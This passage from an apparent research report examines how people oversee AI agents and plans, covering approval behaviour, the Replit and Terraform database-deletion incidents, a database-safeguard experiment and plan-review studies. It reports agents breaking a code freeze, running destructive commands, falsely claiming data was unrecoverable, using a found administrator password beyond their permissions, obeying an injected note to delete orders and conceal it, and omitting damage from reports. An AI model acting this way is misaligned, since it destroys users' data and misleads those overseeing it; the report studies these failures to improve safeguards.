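Survey respondents similarly said they modified agents' code about half the time. Of those asked about high-level planning, such as designing a whole project, 23 described agents as unsuitable and 13 as suitable. But 28 considered agents suitable for following a well-defined plan, and only two disagreed.

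### Task, experience and being observed

Being observed probably explains part of the difference. It would be awkward to accept code unread while describing your thoughts to a researcher, and a 45-minute session is too short for much fatigue to set in. The survey doesn't have this problem, but people tend to overstate how careful they are, and only about 6% of the developers invited replied. Huang and colleagues also deliberately looked for developers likely to be having some success with agents.

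But it's unlikely to be the whole explanation. Anthropic's testers also knew someone was evaluating them, and most still approved the dangerous command.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 did so in more than 40%. This suggests that experienced developers are not simply more careful.

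But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is the agent's work from the user's message until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift in oversight from approving each action in advance to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That seems partly right. In a separate sample of interruptions, the most common reason was to correct the agent or supply missing technical information, but only 32% were for this reason. Another 17% were because the user found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. Someone who lets an agent run for longer also has more chances to interrupt it. Interrupting works only if the user notices a problem, so it offers little protection against silent errors.

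Knowing the task seems to have a different effect from spending time with the tool. In the sessions that Anthropic classified, a prompt from an expert in the task led to about 12 agent actions, compared with about five for a novice. But the experts' sessions reached a confirmed success about twice as often. Experts may need fewer checks along the way because they can give precise instructions and recognize bad results. These findings again rely on a model's judgement of the transcripts, and a session that looks successful can still contain an unnoticed mistake.

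The three developers who didn't necessarily read the agent's code fit this pattern. They had professional experience but were working outside their own area, where reading the code would have taken longer and revealed less. They judged the code by running it, as the scientists in the previous section often did.

The most important difference between these studies is probably the kind of decision people had to make. Huang and colleagues watched people design features and review code they would have to maintain. Anthropic's testers had to notice one bad command in a project that wasn't theirs. GitHub reviewers fall in between, because they care about the project but didn't design the change. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, about 70% of respondents said they supervise an agent more closely when the task is important or risky.

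A single developer could easily write the plan, approve 60 commands without reading them, and then review the finished code line by line, all in one afternoon. This is sensible for most programming tasks, because the code review can still catch a bad edit. But a review at the end can't prevent the damage from a command that does harm as soon as it runs.

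## When an agent's mistake reaches a live database

In July 2025 a Replit coding agent deleted the live database of an app it was helping to build, although the user had repeatedly told it not to change anything. The user, Jason Lemkin, founded SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. He was trying out Replit's platform, which builds apps from plain-language descriptions, and posting about it as he went.

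### Replit's agent and Jason Lemkin's database

Serious problems began on 17 July, the eighth day of the trial. Lemkin complained that the agent was hiding bugs by creating "fake data, fake reports", according to TechTarget, and that it had misreported a test.

The project had a file with instructions for the agent to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a report by the German technology news site heise. Lemkin had also declared a freeze on all changes. According to SaaStr's own account, there were eleven warnings in capital letters.

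But nothing in the software enforced the freeze. At the time, Replit used a single database for previews, testing and the published app, so an agent working on the app could also change its live records. Lemkin's team hadn't realized this.

On 18 July Lemkin reported that the agent had deleted the database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. In screenshots he posted, the agent wrote that the database had appeared empty and that it had run `npm run db:push` without permission. Each project defines what that shortcut does, but commands with similar names usually make a database match the structure written in the code. Prisma, a database software company, warns that these commands delete any data that no longer fits, but there would have been none to delete if the database had really been empty.

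The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", but it gave that explanation afterward, in reply to Lemkin's questions, so the explanation is weak evidence of why the agent ran the command. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion itself.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that no automatic backups existed. The Stack notes that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that also reversed database changes. SaaStr attributes the false answer partly to the agent's lack of access to Replit's documentation on backups. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin did recover the data. The records were real, but the app was only a demo, according to heise.

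Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" on 20 July and offered Lemkin a refund. By then Replit had begun to separate the development database, which the agent works on, from the production database behind the published app. It also improved its rollback tools, gave the agent access to the documentation, and promised a planning-only mode, which it released on 5 September 2025.

According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the production database and can only read a copy of it. Changes to the database's structure reach production only when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a copy of the production database with the changes applied, and waits for approval.

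Replit has loosened the planning restriction. In its 2026 guidance, it tells users to ask for a plan in ordinary language, without a separate mode, and to say so if they don't want the agent to carry it out. This seems to make the restriction an instruction again, the kind of safeguard that failed in July 2025. But an agent that ignores it can now do much less harm, because it has no write access to production.

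### Which part was over-reliance

The agent broke the freeze without giving Lemkin a chance to accept or reject the command, so he did not over-rely on it then. Even a user who carefully read every permission prompt would have lost the same records.

Lemkin relied on the agent too much only in a looser sense. He kept using it after it had ignored earlier instructions, and it was unwise to trust another instruction to hold it back, but he wasn't accepting work that he could have checked.

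Replit designed the agent to have access to live data. Users of a commercial platform can reasonably expect it to keep experiments away from customer records, and Masad agreed that such a deletion "should never be possible".

Lemkin over-relied on the agent when he believed its claim about the rollback, which the quick-start guide would have shown to be false. He told Fortune that, knowing what he knows now, he "would have challenged that". The mistake seems to have caused him delay and worry but no loss of data. It could have done much more harm, since SaaStr writes that the false claim nearly prevented the recovery.

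A similar loss happened in February 2026 because the user, who was watching the agent, let it continue. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records what it manages in a "state file". He had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform began creating duplicates of existing systems. He asked the agent to delete the duplicates, then copied the old file over. The agent loaded it without his noticing and said it would run `terraform destroy`, which it described as "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev thought this "looked logical" and didn't stop it. The command deleted two and a half years of student work from DataTalks.Club, his course platform, along with the automated snapshots. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see and restored it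 24 hours later.

That loss began with a setup mistake on a new laptop (Fortune, 2026), but Grigorev could also have checked the agent's proposal, because Terraform can list everything it is about to delete. He writes that he "over-relied on the AI agent", which fits this report's definition. He now reviews every Terraform plan and runs destructive commands himself.

### An experiment with nobody checking

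These incidents don't show how much each safeguard helps in general. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) compares several safeguards using data from an invented online shop. The agents' commands ran without anyone approving them, so the experiment measures what happens when people let everything through. The researchers, who develop a database tool, registered their hypotheses in October 2026, before the main runs.

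One part of the study used no AI. The researchers wrote 22 typical mistakes themselves, such as deleting a table or changing every row, and ran them on four databases with and without restricted permissions, command filters and backups, for a total of 792 combinations.

In the other part's 9,468 trials, six small open models worked as agents on nine database systems. Their tasks included freeing disk space, clearing out test data and fixing a failing report. Each agent had either a standard installation's full access or a restricted login, and there were no prepared backups. The researchers marked every fiftieth live record as protected. A trial counted as a permanent loss if the agent wrongly deleted or altered a protected record and the database's built-in tools couldn't restore it.

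With full access, the four main models caused a permanent loss in 392 of 3,887 trials, or about 10%. In 215 of those trials, they destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table. They destroyed or changed original records in just under 5% of all trials. Losses would probably be far rarer in daily use, since two thirds of the tasks contained a deliberate hazard.

The title's question of what decides the damage has no clear answer. With full access, loss rates ranged from 0% to 15.5% across databases and from 3.0% to 16.8% across models, so neither the database nor the model clearly mattered more.

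One task, which resembled Lemkin's freeze, told the agent to change nothing and report how many orders customers had cancelled. None of the 324 trials with full access lost a protected record. But counting orders gives an agent little reason to change anything, whereas Replit's agent was in the middle of building an app.

The models had at most 35 billion parameters and ran on one laptop, so the loss rates may not apply to current commercial agents. Stronger models would probably make fewer clumsy mistakes, but they still make some. The AI Incident Database lists an April 2026 case in which an agent reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, which serves car-rental businesses. Each database had only about a dozen distinct tasks, so differences between databases are uncertain. The researchers added several useful analyses, including the separate count of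 original records, after seeing the first results.

### Restricted permissions

A database checks each command against the permissions of the login that sends it. If an analyst's assistant has a read-only login, the database rejects a command to delete orders, whether or not the analyst read it. Permissions limit the harm each error can do, but they don't reduce the number of errors people accept.

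The restricted logins in Kaya and colleagues' experiment allowed more than read-only access. They generally blocked commands that remove or empty a whole database table, but most still let agents change and delete individual records, which many applications need to do. The table shows the share of trials with a permanent loss on four of the systems. Valkey keeps data in memory for speed, and Kafka stores streams of events.

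| | Any protected records, full access | Any protected records, restricted | Original records, full access | Original records, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 0% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 0% | 3.2% | 0% |

On Valkey and Kafka, the restrictions blocked the commands that had caused most of the losses. On PostgreSQL and MySQL, they mainly protected the backup copy, because agents destroyed original records with deletions that the login still allowed. When the database blocked them from emptying a table to free disk space, some agents deleted its rows instead, in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL.

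About half of the losses of original records on PostgreSQL came from a task that only required the agent to summarize recent support notes. One note contained an instruction for "automated assistants" to delete all cancelled orders and not mention it. On the four systems that use standard SQL, agents that read the note followed the instruction 35% to 48% of the time. Someone who asks for a summary has no reason to check afterwards whether any orders are missing. A read-only login would have been enough for the task and would have blocked the deletion.

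Restrictions can also fail if the agent finds a more powerful login. The researchers planted an administrator's password in one of the shop's tables. Agents with restricted logins found it in 106 trials and used it in 24 of those, usually to make a change that the task required but their own login didn't allow. The PocketOS agent likewise used an access token it had found in an unrelated file.

With restricted logins, the models' success on simple tasks fell by at most nine percentage points, and the drop could have been due to chance. On three systems, including Valkey and Kafka, the models did so badly with full access that the researchers couldn't tell whether restricting it made them worse. The restrictions block legitimate changes to a table's structure, so a person has to make those changes or grant temporary access.

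### Transactions and test copies

A transaction groups changes so that the database either keeps all of them or cancels all of them. Suppose an assistant means to mark one order as shipped but leaves out the order number. If the command runs inside a transaction, the database reports that it changed 48,000 rows, and the assistant or the user can cancel the change until someone commits the transaction.

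Transactions give little protection against a mistake that nobody notices, unless a program checks for it, for instance by cancelling any update that affects more than ten rows. Some databases also can't undo every command in a transaction. When Kaya and colleagues deleted a table inside a transaction and then cancelled the transaction, PostgreSQL and SQLite restored the table, but MySQL and MariaDB had already made the deletion permanent.

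A test copy protects live data from an agent's mistakes only if the agent's login can't reach the live data. In the experiment, the login could reach both. In 23 of the 57 Valkey trials with a loss under full access, the loss came from commands that were meant to empty the test data but emptied the live data because every connection started there. None of the permission settings or command filters in the scripted part of the experiment stopped a test-data cleanup that ran on live data by mistake. Replit's separation is stronger because its agent has no write access to production.

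Separate databases replace many risky moments with one, when someone approves the move from the test copy to the live system. A user who approves it without checking can still lose data. For example, if a Replit user renames a column and doesn't confirm the rename when publishing, Replit drops the column's data.

### Backups

Backups limit the harm of almost any deletion, including one the agent had permission to make. Of the 80 combinations of a scripted mistake and a database, 68 permanently destroyed protected records when there were no backups, and none did when the databases had the backups their documentation recommends.

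That result shows the recommended procedures work, but real recoveries are harder. The researchers made each backup just before the mistake, with no new orders in between. A shop that restores last night's backup loses today's orders unless it also keeps a log of every change, which it can replay up to the moment before the mistake. Even a complete log doesn't make it simple to repair a wrong price update from three weeks ago, because the shop wants to keep everything customers have done since.

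Some databases also keep copies automatically. Cassandra saves a copy of a table before anyone empties or deletes it, and these copies reversed 82 of the 83 losses in Cassandra databases. ClickHouse keeps a deleted table for only eight minutes by default, which is too short for someone who notices the loss the next morning.

A backup also has to be out of the agent's reach. Grigorev's snapshots disappeared with his database, PocketOS lost the backups it stored on the same volume as its data, and more than half of the losses in the experiment involved a backup copy kept beside the live data. Grigorev now keeps copies that Terraform doesn't manage and restores one every night to make sure it works.

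Anyone restoring data also needs to know what the agent changed, and the agent's report is unreliable. Of the 739 trials in which the four main models did damage, at least 149 (20%) ended without a usable account of it, mostly because the agent ran out of turns before reporting. At least 26 of the 616 reports the agents wrote omitted or denied the damage. Lemkin's agent made the opposite error and described recoverable data as lost. Kaya and colleagues recommend comparing the database before and after the agent's work, which would expose both kinds of false report.

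### Wrong analyses that only read data

These protections work even when people approve commands without reading them, as most of Anthropic's testers did, so they are more dependable than asking users to be careful. But they only protect against changes to data, and an analyst's assistant mostly reads data. A read-only login still allows the online shop's revenue query that counts an order twice, and the database returns the inflated figure without an error. There is nothing to roll back, because the query didn't change the database.

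The harm comes later, when someone sets a budget using the wrong figure. Stricter permissions wouldn't help unless they stopped the assistant from reading the orders, and then it couldn't answer the question. A company can limit what an agent can destroy without anyone reading its commands, but a person or another program has to check the query or its result to catch the doubled order.

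## Two experiments on how people review AI plans

An analyst could catch the doubled order before any query exists, if the plan mentions the join and the analyst thinks about what the join will do. Reviewing the plan looks like an easy safeguard because a plan is shorter than the code that follows it and takes almost no effort to change. The approval rates from Atlassian and Claude Code can't show whether this review works, but two controlled experiments tested this with plans whose faults the researchers already knew. In one, people could edit the plan, and in the other, they had to answer questions about it before giving their verdict.

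### Editing plans and supervising each step

In their *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment, He and colleagues gave 248 people six everyday tasks to do with an AI agent: exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, booking a TV repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old, and worked in a simulation, so no real money moved. For each task, the agent presented a plan and then carried it out step by step.

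The experiment had a two-by-two design. About half of the participants could edit the plan, while the others saw it but couldn't change it. Separately, half could approve or correct each action as the agent carried out the plan, while for the others the agent ran without stopping. This produced four groups of 60 to 64 people, who took part in planning, execution, both or neither.

The currency task asked the agent to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then to sell 5,000 dollars for euros. Shortened, its plan was:

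1. Log in to the account.
2. Conduct the foreign exchange transactions.
   - 2.1 Buy 10,000 euros.
   - 2.2 Sell 5,000 US dollars.

This plan covers everything the user asked for, but the software turns each main step into exactly one action. Step 2 contains two transactions, so the agent buys the euros and never sells the dollars. The tutorial explained the one-action rule. Participants allowed to edit the plan could rewrite, add, or delete steps, or click a "Split step" button, which here would make the sale a separate step 3.

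People who supervised the execution saw each action before it ran. They could let it proceed, give the agent feedback, or choose a different action and fill in the details themselves. But they couldn't change the plan, so anyone who noticed the missing sale at this stage was too late to add a step for it.

Three of the six starting plans were good, and the other three, including the currency plan, had a flaw. The credit card plan left out a step to look up the full card number, and the repair plan ended with a step the agent couldn't carry out.

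### Better repairs, worse good plans, and the same trust

The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5 and checked whether the agent completed the task correctly. They asked participants whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. They counted this trust as calibrated if a participant trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted one rated lower. Similarly, they compared participants' trust in the execution with the actual result.

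| Participants took part in | Neither stage | Execution only | Planning only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average plan quality (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Tasks completed correctly | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Calibrated trust in the plan | 51% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Calibrated trust in the execution | 66% | 65% | 64% | 65% |

(The last row leaves out tasks where a participant's edits had made the plan worse.)

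Editing slightly lowered the average quality of the plans, and the differences in overall success could easily be due to chance. Trusting every plan would have scored 50% on calibration of trust, and no group did better than that.

The results differed greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. The trust figures below come from the 127 people who couldn't edit the plans, so they all judged the same ones.

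| Task | Starting plan | Trusted the plan | Success, neither stage | Success, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 84% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card | Flawed | 84% | 78% | 75% |
| TV repair | Flawed | 94% | 44% | 52% |
| Alarms | Good | 95% | 95% | 82% |
| Flights | Good | 86% | 98% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Good | 81% | 6% | 22% |

On average, these people trusted 87% of the flawed plans and 87% of the good ones. If trusting a plan counts as accepting it, c and w in the earlier formula were equal, as they were for the reviewer who rejected plans at random.

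That is a bad result, but the measure somewhat overstates the problem. Participants had to say whether the plan could lead to a correct outcome, and the flawed credit card plan did so 78% of the time when nobody intervened. Trusting it was therefore fairly sensible, but it counted as a misjudgement. Trusting the Japan plan counted as good judgement because the plan had the top rating, although the agent then usually picked the wrong itinerary. The currency plan is the clearest case of misplaced trust, since 84% of people trusted it even though it could not succeed without an edit.

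No currency exchanges succeeded with the original plan, but about 12% did when people could edit it. Supervising the execution helped most with the trip to Japan, where some participants noticed that the itinerary didn't match the request. Among people who couldn't edit the plan, success on that task rose from 6% to 23% with supervision. Despite these improvements, most people missed the fault.

On the alarm task, participants made a good plan worse when they could edit it, and success fell from about 92% to 79%. Across all tasks, participants deleted steps 394 times, added them 183 times and split them 126 times. One complained that the plans were "far, far too detailed", and some people may have deleted details that the agent needed. People may also assume that a plan needs editing when they are given an edit button.

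Taking part in a stage made people less confident in it, but this lower confidence didn't make their trust any better calibrated. The group that took part in neither stage was the most confident about both the plans and the execution, although it did about as well as the others. Editing plans also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration. People who took part in both stages needed longer, so the researchers paid them for 40 minutes instead of the planned 30.

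### Plausible wording as an explanation

He et al. suggest that plausible plans misled people. All the plans had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the user wanted. One participant wrote that "the plans look nice", and another mostly left them unchanged because "they looked fine". Across all participants, trust in a plan barely correlated with its quality (0.06).

This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment didn't test it, because every plan was neatly written. The flaws may have been hard to recognize. To reject the currency plan, a participant had to remember a rule about the software, since the plan would make sense to someone who knew only banking. An expert who knew the rule might have caught the flaw however well the plan read. A better test would put the same flaw in a polished plan and a clumsy one and compare how often people noticed it.

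The three tasks with flawed plans were also the three that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of a flaw from the effect of the stakes. But higher stakes should have made people more suspicious of the flawed plans, and people trusted those plans as often as the others.

A smaller study, *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), hints that letting people have a plan revised can increase their trust without improving their judgement. It asked 30 people to judge an AI's plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. Half of the plans were wrong. When participants could pick a line and have GPT-4o rewrite the plan from there, their trust averaged 4.45 out of 7, compared with 3.85 without this option. But they judged an average of 1.38 out of 2 plans correctly, compared with 1.52 without it.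 Neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers suspect that people assumed a revised plan was better and checked it less.

### Questions before the final verdict

An interface can make users think about a specific point before they can go on, instead of giving them more control. Designers call such a step a cognitive forcing function. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several with 199 people. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the steps reduced over-reliance but didn't eliminate it, while explanations didn't reduce it.

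Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to plans. They recruited 214 people online, in Britain and the United States, to review AI output for five writing tasks. GPT-4o had written a plan for each task and a draft that followed the plan. Participants saw both, rated how close they were to ready, and then did one of four things before giving a final rating and written feedback:

| Group | People | Before the final rating |
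|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 45 | Choose at least one step and say what it takes for granted |
| What-if | 50 | Name the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed |
| Both | 59 | Answer the assumptions questions, then the what-if questions |
| No questions | 60 | Click "Proceed" |

One task was to report on user reviews of a productivity app. Many reviews complained about unreliable syncing and vanishing reminders, but step 5 of the plan was to emphasize the positives, so the draft described users as largely happy. Participants who chose to examine that step had to say which assumptions lay behind it. One option was "Highlighting positives maintains team confidence and that is most important". Another was about the value of a balanced view, and participants could also write their own answer.

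The what-if group first picked the most critical step from a list, then answered the same question for every task: "What happens if this step fails or changes?"

Two other tasks had planted flaws. The plan for summarizing a council meeting left out the follow-up actions that the instructions had asked for, and the plan for a news summary contained irrelevant steps. The researchers compared each person's written feedback with the known flaw. They counted it as over-reliance when someone accepted the plan or draft for one of these three tasks despite the flaw, so their measure directly estimates w. Everyone knew that good feedback could earn a bonus, so even the group without questions had a reason to look for problems.

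### How much the questions helped

The assumptions group over-relied least and the what-if group most, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.008 after correcting for multiple comparisons). The effect size, measured by Cramér's V, was 0.19 on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). If the two groups were similar in size, the shares of flawed plans they accepted differed by at most about 20 percentage points.

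The experiment is decent evidence that assumptions questions work better than what-if questions. It is only weak evidence that they work better than a "Proceed" button with no questions, because that difference wasn't significant, and this comparison matters more to a designer. The what-if group over-relied more than the group with no questions, though this could be chance.

Asking both kinds of question didn't help either. That group over-relied more than the assumptions group, but its rate wasn't significantly different from any other group's. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that a second set of questions may have divided people's attention too much.

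The assumptions questions didn't seem to add to the workload. Average workload ratings didn't differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.39), and people found the assumptions questions less demanding than the combination (p = 0.01).

These tests treat each judgement as independent, although every person made several. The researchers also fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between people and tasks. It looks at accuracy on all five tasks, so it also counts people who found fault with a good plan. At first sight it contradicts the main result:

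| | Accuracy according to the model |
|---|---|
| Assumptions | 33% |
| Both | 42% |
| No questions | 52% |
| What-if | 58% |

The model ranks the four groups in exactly the opposite order from the raw data, in which the assumptions group was the most accurate and the what-if group the least. It also makes the flawed tasks look easier than the others, although participants did worse on them. The most likely explanation is that the model predicts mistakes and the paper labels them as correct answers. If so, assumptions questions would have cut mistakes from 52% to 33%, a large benefit. But the paper doesn't mention the contradiction, and it gives p-values of both 0.002 and 0.33 for this comparison. Someone would have to rerun the analysis to resolve these inconsistencies.

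Dropouts could also have affected the result. The researchers assigned people to the four groups in rotation, so the groups should have started out about the same size, but only 45 people finished in the assumptions group, compared with 60 in the group with no questions. If less patient people were more likely to quit when they met the assumptions questions, those who stayed would have been more careful from the start.

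### Why the assumptions questions may have worked

According to Ghosh and colleagues, finding an assumption takes less mental effort than imagining a different plan and working out its consequences. That may be true, but GPT-4o also wrote the assumptions options separately for each step, while the what-if questions came from a template. A participant who opened the assumptions question about step 5 read that the step put team confidence first, which comes close to pointing out the flaw. The advantage may therefore come from how specific the questions were, not from the kind of thinking they call for.

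Asking about the steps in a plan also can't directly reveal a missing one. The council plan had six reasonable steps and a missing seventh, so participants could have examined every assumption without being asked about follow-up actions. The marketing staff in Virk and Liu's study also missed omissions more often than faulty steps. Ghosh and colleagues don't break down over-reliance by both task and group, so it's unclear whether the assumptions questions helped with the missing step.

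The researchers also interviewed 12 other people, who thought aloud while reviewing the same plans with assumptions questions, with what-if questions and with neither. Before seeing any questions, five of the 12 concentrated on the draft and three used the plan only for reference. Both kinds of question led people to look at steps they had skipped and often to return to the source material. People can't find flaws in steps they haven't read, so this may be a large part of the questions' benefit.

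One participant skimmed the draft of the app report and didn't know where to begin checking it. The question about assumptions led them back to one step, where they noticed that the AI seemed to rely on information it didn't have. Another participant said the questions "guided me on what path to take".

The what-if questions led some people to useful doubts about the plan, but one person called them "more mental work than I expected". Many people also didn't use the questions as intended. They rechecked the plan's logic, which is closer to the purpose of the assumptions questions, instead of imagining what would follow from a change.

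### What users prefer and what helps them

According to the paper's summary, users found the what-if questions more helpful than the assumptions questions. The ratings don't really support this, because the difference between those two groups wasn't significant. In the interviews, six people preferred the assumptions questions, four preferred the what-if questions, and one preferred no questions.

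The mismatch is clearer among people who answered both kinds of question. They rated the questions significantly more helpful than either of the other groups rated theirs, but they didn't over-rely significantly less. Answering more questions may feel like more thorough checking. A company that chose a design by asking users which one helped would probably have picked the one with both kinds of question.

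Ghosh and colleagues describe a different mismatch in Buçinca's earlier experiment, where the forcing functions that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones people found frustrating. The assumptions questions seem to avoid that problem, since people didn't find them especially demanding. But in both experiments, users' opinions were a poor guide to which design catches the most mistakes.

### Freedom to edit compared with a narrow question

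Users with an edit button still have to decide whether anything is wrong, where it is and how to fix it. In He and colleagues' experiment, 104 of the 121 people who could edit changed at least one plan, so most were willing to make changes, but they weren't good at telling which plans needed changing. A question about assumptions leaves users less to work out, because it directs them to one step and they consider what must be true for that step to make sense.

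The two experiments used different models, tasks, flaws and participants, so they don't show that asking users questions works better than letting them edit the plan. Answering a question doesn't fix the plan, so users still need a way to change it once they've found a fault. A follow-up experiment could let all participants edit the same plans, but first ask half of the participants a question about each plan's assumptions. If the question helps, that half should repair more of the flawed plans and leave more of the sound ones unchanged.

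The questions would also need to address the right assumptions, since an assistant could easily ask about ten harmless ones and miss the one that matters. *Waypoint* (2026) points out that coding agents' plans already contain many assumptions without showing which need attention.

### How far the results apply to code and data work

Neither experiment used a real repository or database schema, and participants reviewed work that wasn't theirs. A developer who knows the code may spot a bad step that an outsider would accept. But plans for code are often longer and more technical than a six-step plan for a news summary, and a flaw may depend on a file the plan doesn't mention.

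The timing also differs from a coding agent's plan mode, where the developer has to judge the plan before any code exists. Ghosh and colleagues showed people the plan and the finished draft together, so a participant could notice that the app report was too cheerful and then trace the problem back to the plan. They also offer two ideas they didn't test: assumptions questions should help with plans for programming and data analysis, and what-if questions may be more useful later, for testing unusual cases.

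Some developers already write plans with an agent to expose assumptions and missing details before it starts work (*The Work Behind Delegation*, 2026). In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) list built-in assumptions among the difficulties people have when checking an agent's work. This makes assumptions a sensible target, but doesn't show that a compulsory question about them would catch more errors.

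Even a perfect review of the plan wouldn't be enough, because the agent can still carry it out badly. In He and colleagues' experiment, about a third of the tasks with a top-rated plan ended in a wrong result. Current models are far more reliable than the GPT-3.5 Turbo used in that experiment, so the share is probably much lower now. Still, several developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) relied too much on the plan. They treated it as a faithful account of what the agent had done and reviewed it instead of the code.

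As of December 2026, nobody seems to have repeated either experiment with code or data analysis. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) may come closest to He and colleagues' design. In that study, people revised AI plans that could contain errors, and the tasks included calculation and coding. However, all 13 participants volunteered from one industry research lab and already checked AI output fairly often.

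In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. This is the nearest experiment on code, although participants did not review a plan. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect that passed the automatic checks, which participants knew covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence at least 4 out of 5.

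Knowledge of Python mattered more than familiarity with AI agents. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while people with more experience of agents did no better than those with less. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these rates are rough. A question can direct people to the right line of code, but they still have to understand the line to see what's wrong with it.

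Some tasks contained an obvious defect that made the checks fail. When a silent defect came in the next task, participants caught 12 of 24. When a task with correct code came in between, they caught only 1 of 11. The second group is tiny and the tasks varied in difficulty, but the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty. If the difference is real, a reminder to be careful wears off almost immediately, which is a reason to ask people a question before every important decision instead of warning them once.

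But if an assistant asks questions often, people could start answering them without thinking. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that experienced reviewers may learn to enter meaningless text. Ghosh and colleagues' participants reviewed only five plans in about an hour, too few to show whether this happens. Anthropic's testers were much worse at blocking dangerous commands after 50 prompts. An assistant should probably ask questions only at steps where a mistake would be serious and hard to notice later.

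In data work, the join in the online shop's revenue query would be one of those steps. A good question would be whether the plan assumes that each order has at most one refund. An analyst who knows the shop could answer it in seconds and would see why the total might be wrong. However, the assistant would have to write that question, and it might not do so if it had overlooked multiple refunds when planning the join.

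## Interfaces that show the steps and assumptions of a data analysis

An assistant can list its assumptions on the screen and let users change the wrong ones, instead of questioning users about them. Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024) tried this for data analysis in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*. They had first watched 15 people who regularly analyse data use ChatGPT with a tool that ran its code. Of the 301 prompts these people wrote, 36 corrected an assumption the AI had made. The participants often had to work out the assumptions from the code, which averaged 24 lines per reply.

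### Phases, steps and an ordinary chat

Kazemitabaar and colleagues built two interfaces on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. For example, a user might upload a table of Korean TV dramas and ask for the 20 most popular ones with only one genre.

The Phasewise interface handles the whole task in three phases:

1. **Assumptions.** It lists the columns it considers relevant, such as genre and votes, with its assumptions about each column and about the final output. The user can edit the assumptions, add a column, or open a summary of a column's values.
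2. **Plan.** It lists the steps in plain language, some of them optional, and the user can change them.
3. **Code.** It writes and runs the code, which the user can also edit.

The Stepwise interface handles one small goal at a time, such as cleaning the genre column. It shows the assumptions for that goal, waits for the user's edits, runs the code and shows the result, and only then proposes the next goal.

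For comparison, the researchers built a chat version that also listed its assumptions but didn't let users edit them. It ran the code for the whole task at once, and users had to write another message to change anything.

In the drama task, the AI treated the label "Unknown" as a genre. One participant found the label in Phasewise's summary of the genre column and immediately corrected the assumption. A list of assumptions alone might not have helped, because "each drama has at least one genre" sounds right to anyone who hasn't seen the data.

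### Measured success and reported control

Eighteen people who knew Python used all three interfaces, with two tasks on each. The researchers had altered the data so that the AI always got the tasks wrong without help. They told participants that they were responsible for finding the mistakes. When a participant said a task was finished, a researcher checked the answer and gave a hint if an error remained.

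| | Chat | Phasewise | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks not solved, out of 36 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Hints needed | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| Average time per task | 9 minutes | 11 minutes | 10 minutes |

Because people got hints, the number of tasks they solved is nearly useless as a measure of checking. The number of hints is more informative, because it shows how often people thought they had finished when they hadn't. People needed the fewest hints with Stepwise, but the differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.61). In total, people wrongly declared a task finished 31 times in 108 attempts, although they knew the AI made mistakes.

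Participants' reports were much more favourable. They felt more in control with Phasewise and Stepwise than with the chat, and said the analysis was easier to check and correct. One said that when the assumptions were fixed, they would "just go with it as opposed to being critical". Phasewise also overwhelmed people more than the chat did.

It's unclear how much of this came from the editable assumptions, because Phasewise and Stepwise, unlike the chat version, also let people edit the code and ask questions about the data in a side panel. Participants asked 82 of these questions, about three quarters of them to understand the data and its limits.

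Changing an early step deleted any later changes, so some people avoided going back. The model also sometimes wrote code that did not follow an edited assumption. A user who read only the edited assumption would believe that the analysis followed it.

### SQL queries in steps, diagrams and dialogue

Researchers have tried similar interfaces for text-to-SQL. For a question about the cheapest flight from Los Angeles to Honolulu, a step-by-step explanation of the query might read:

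1. In table flight.
2. Keep the records where the origin is Los Angeles and the destination is Honolulu.
3. Return the lowest price.

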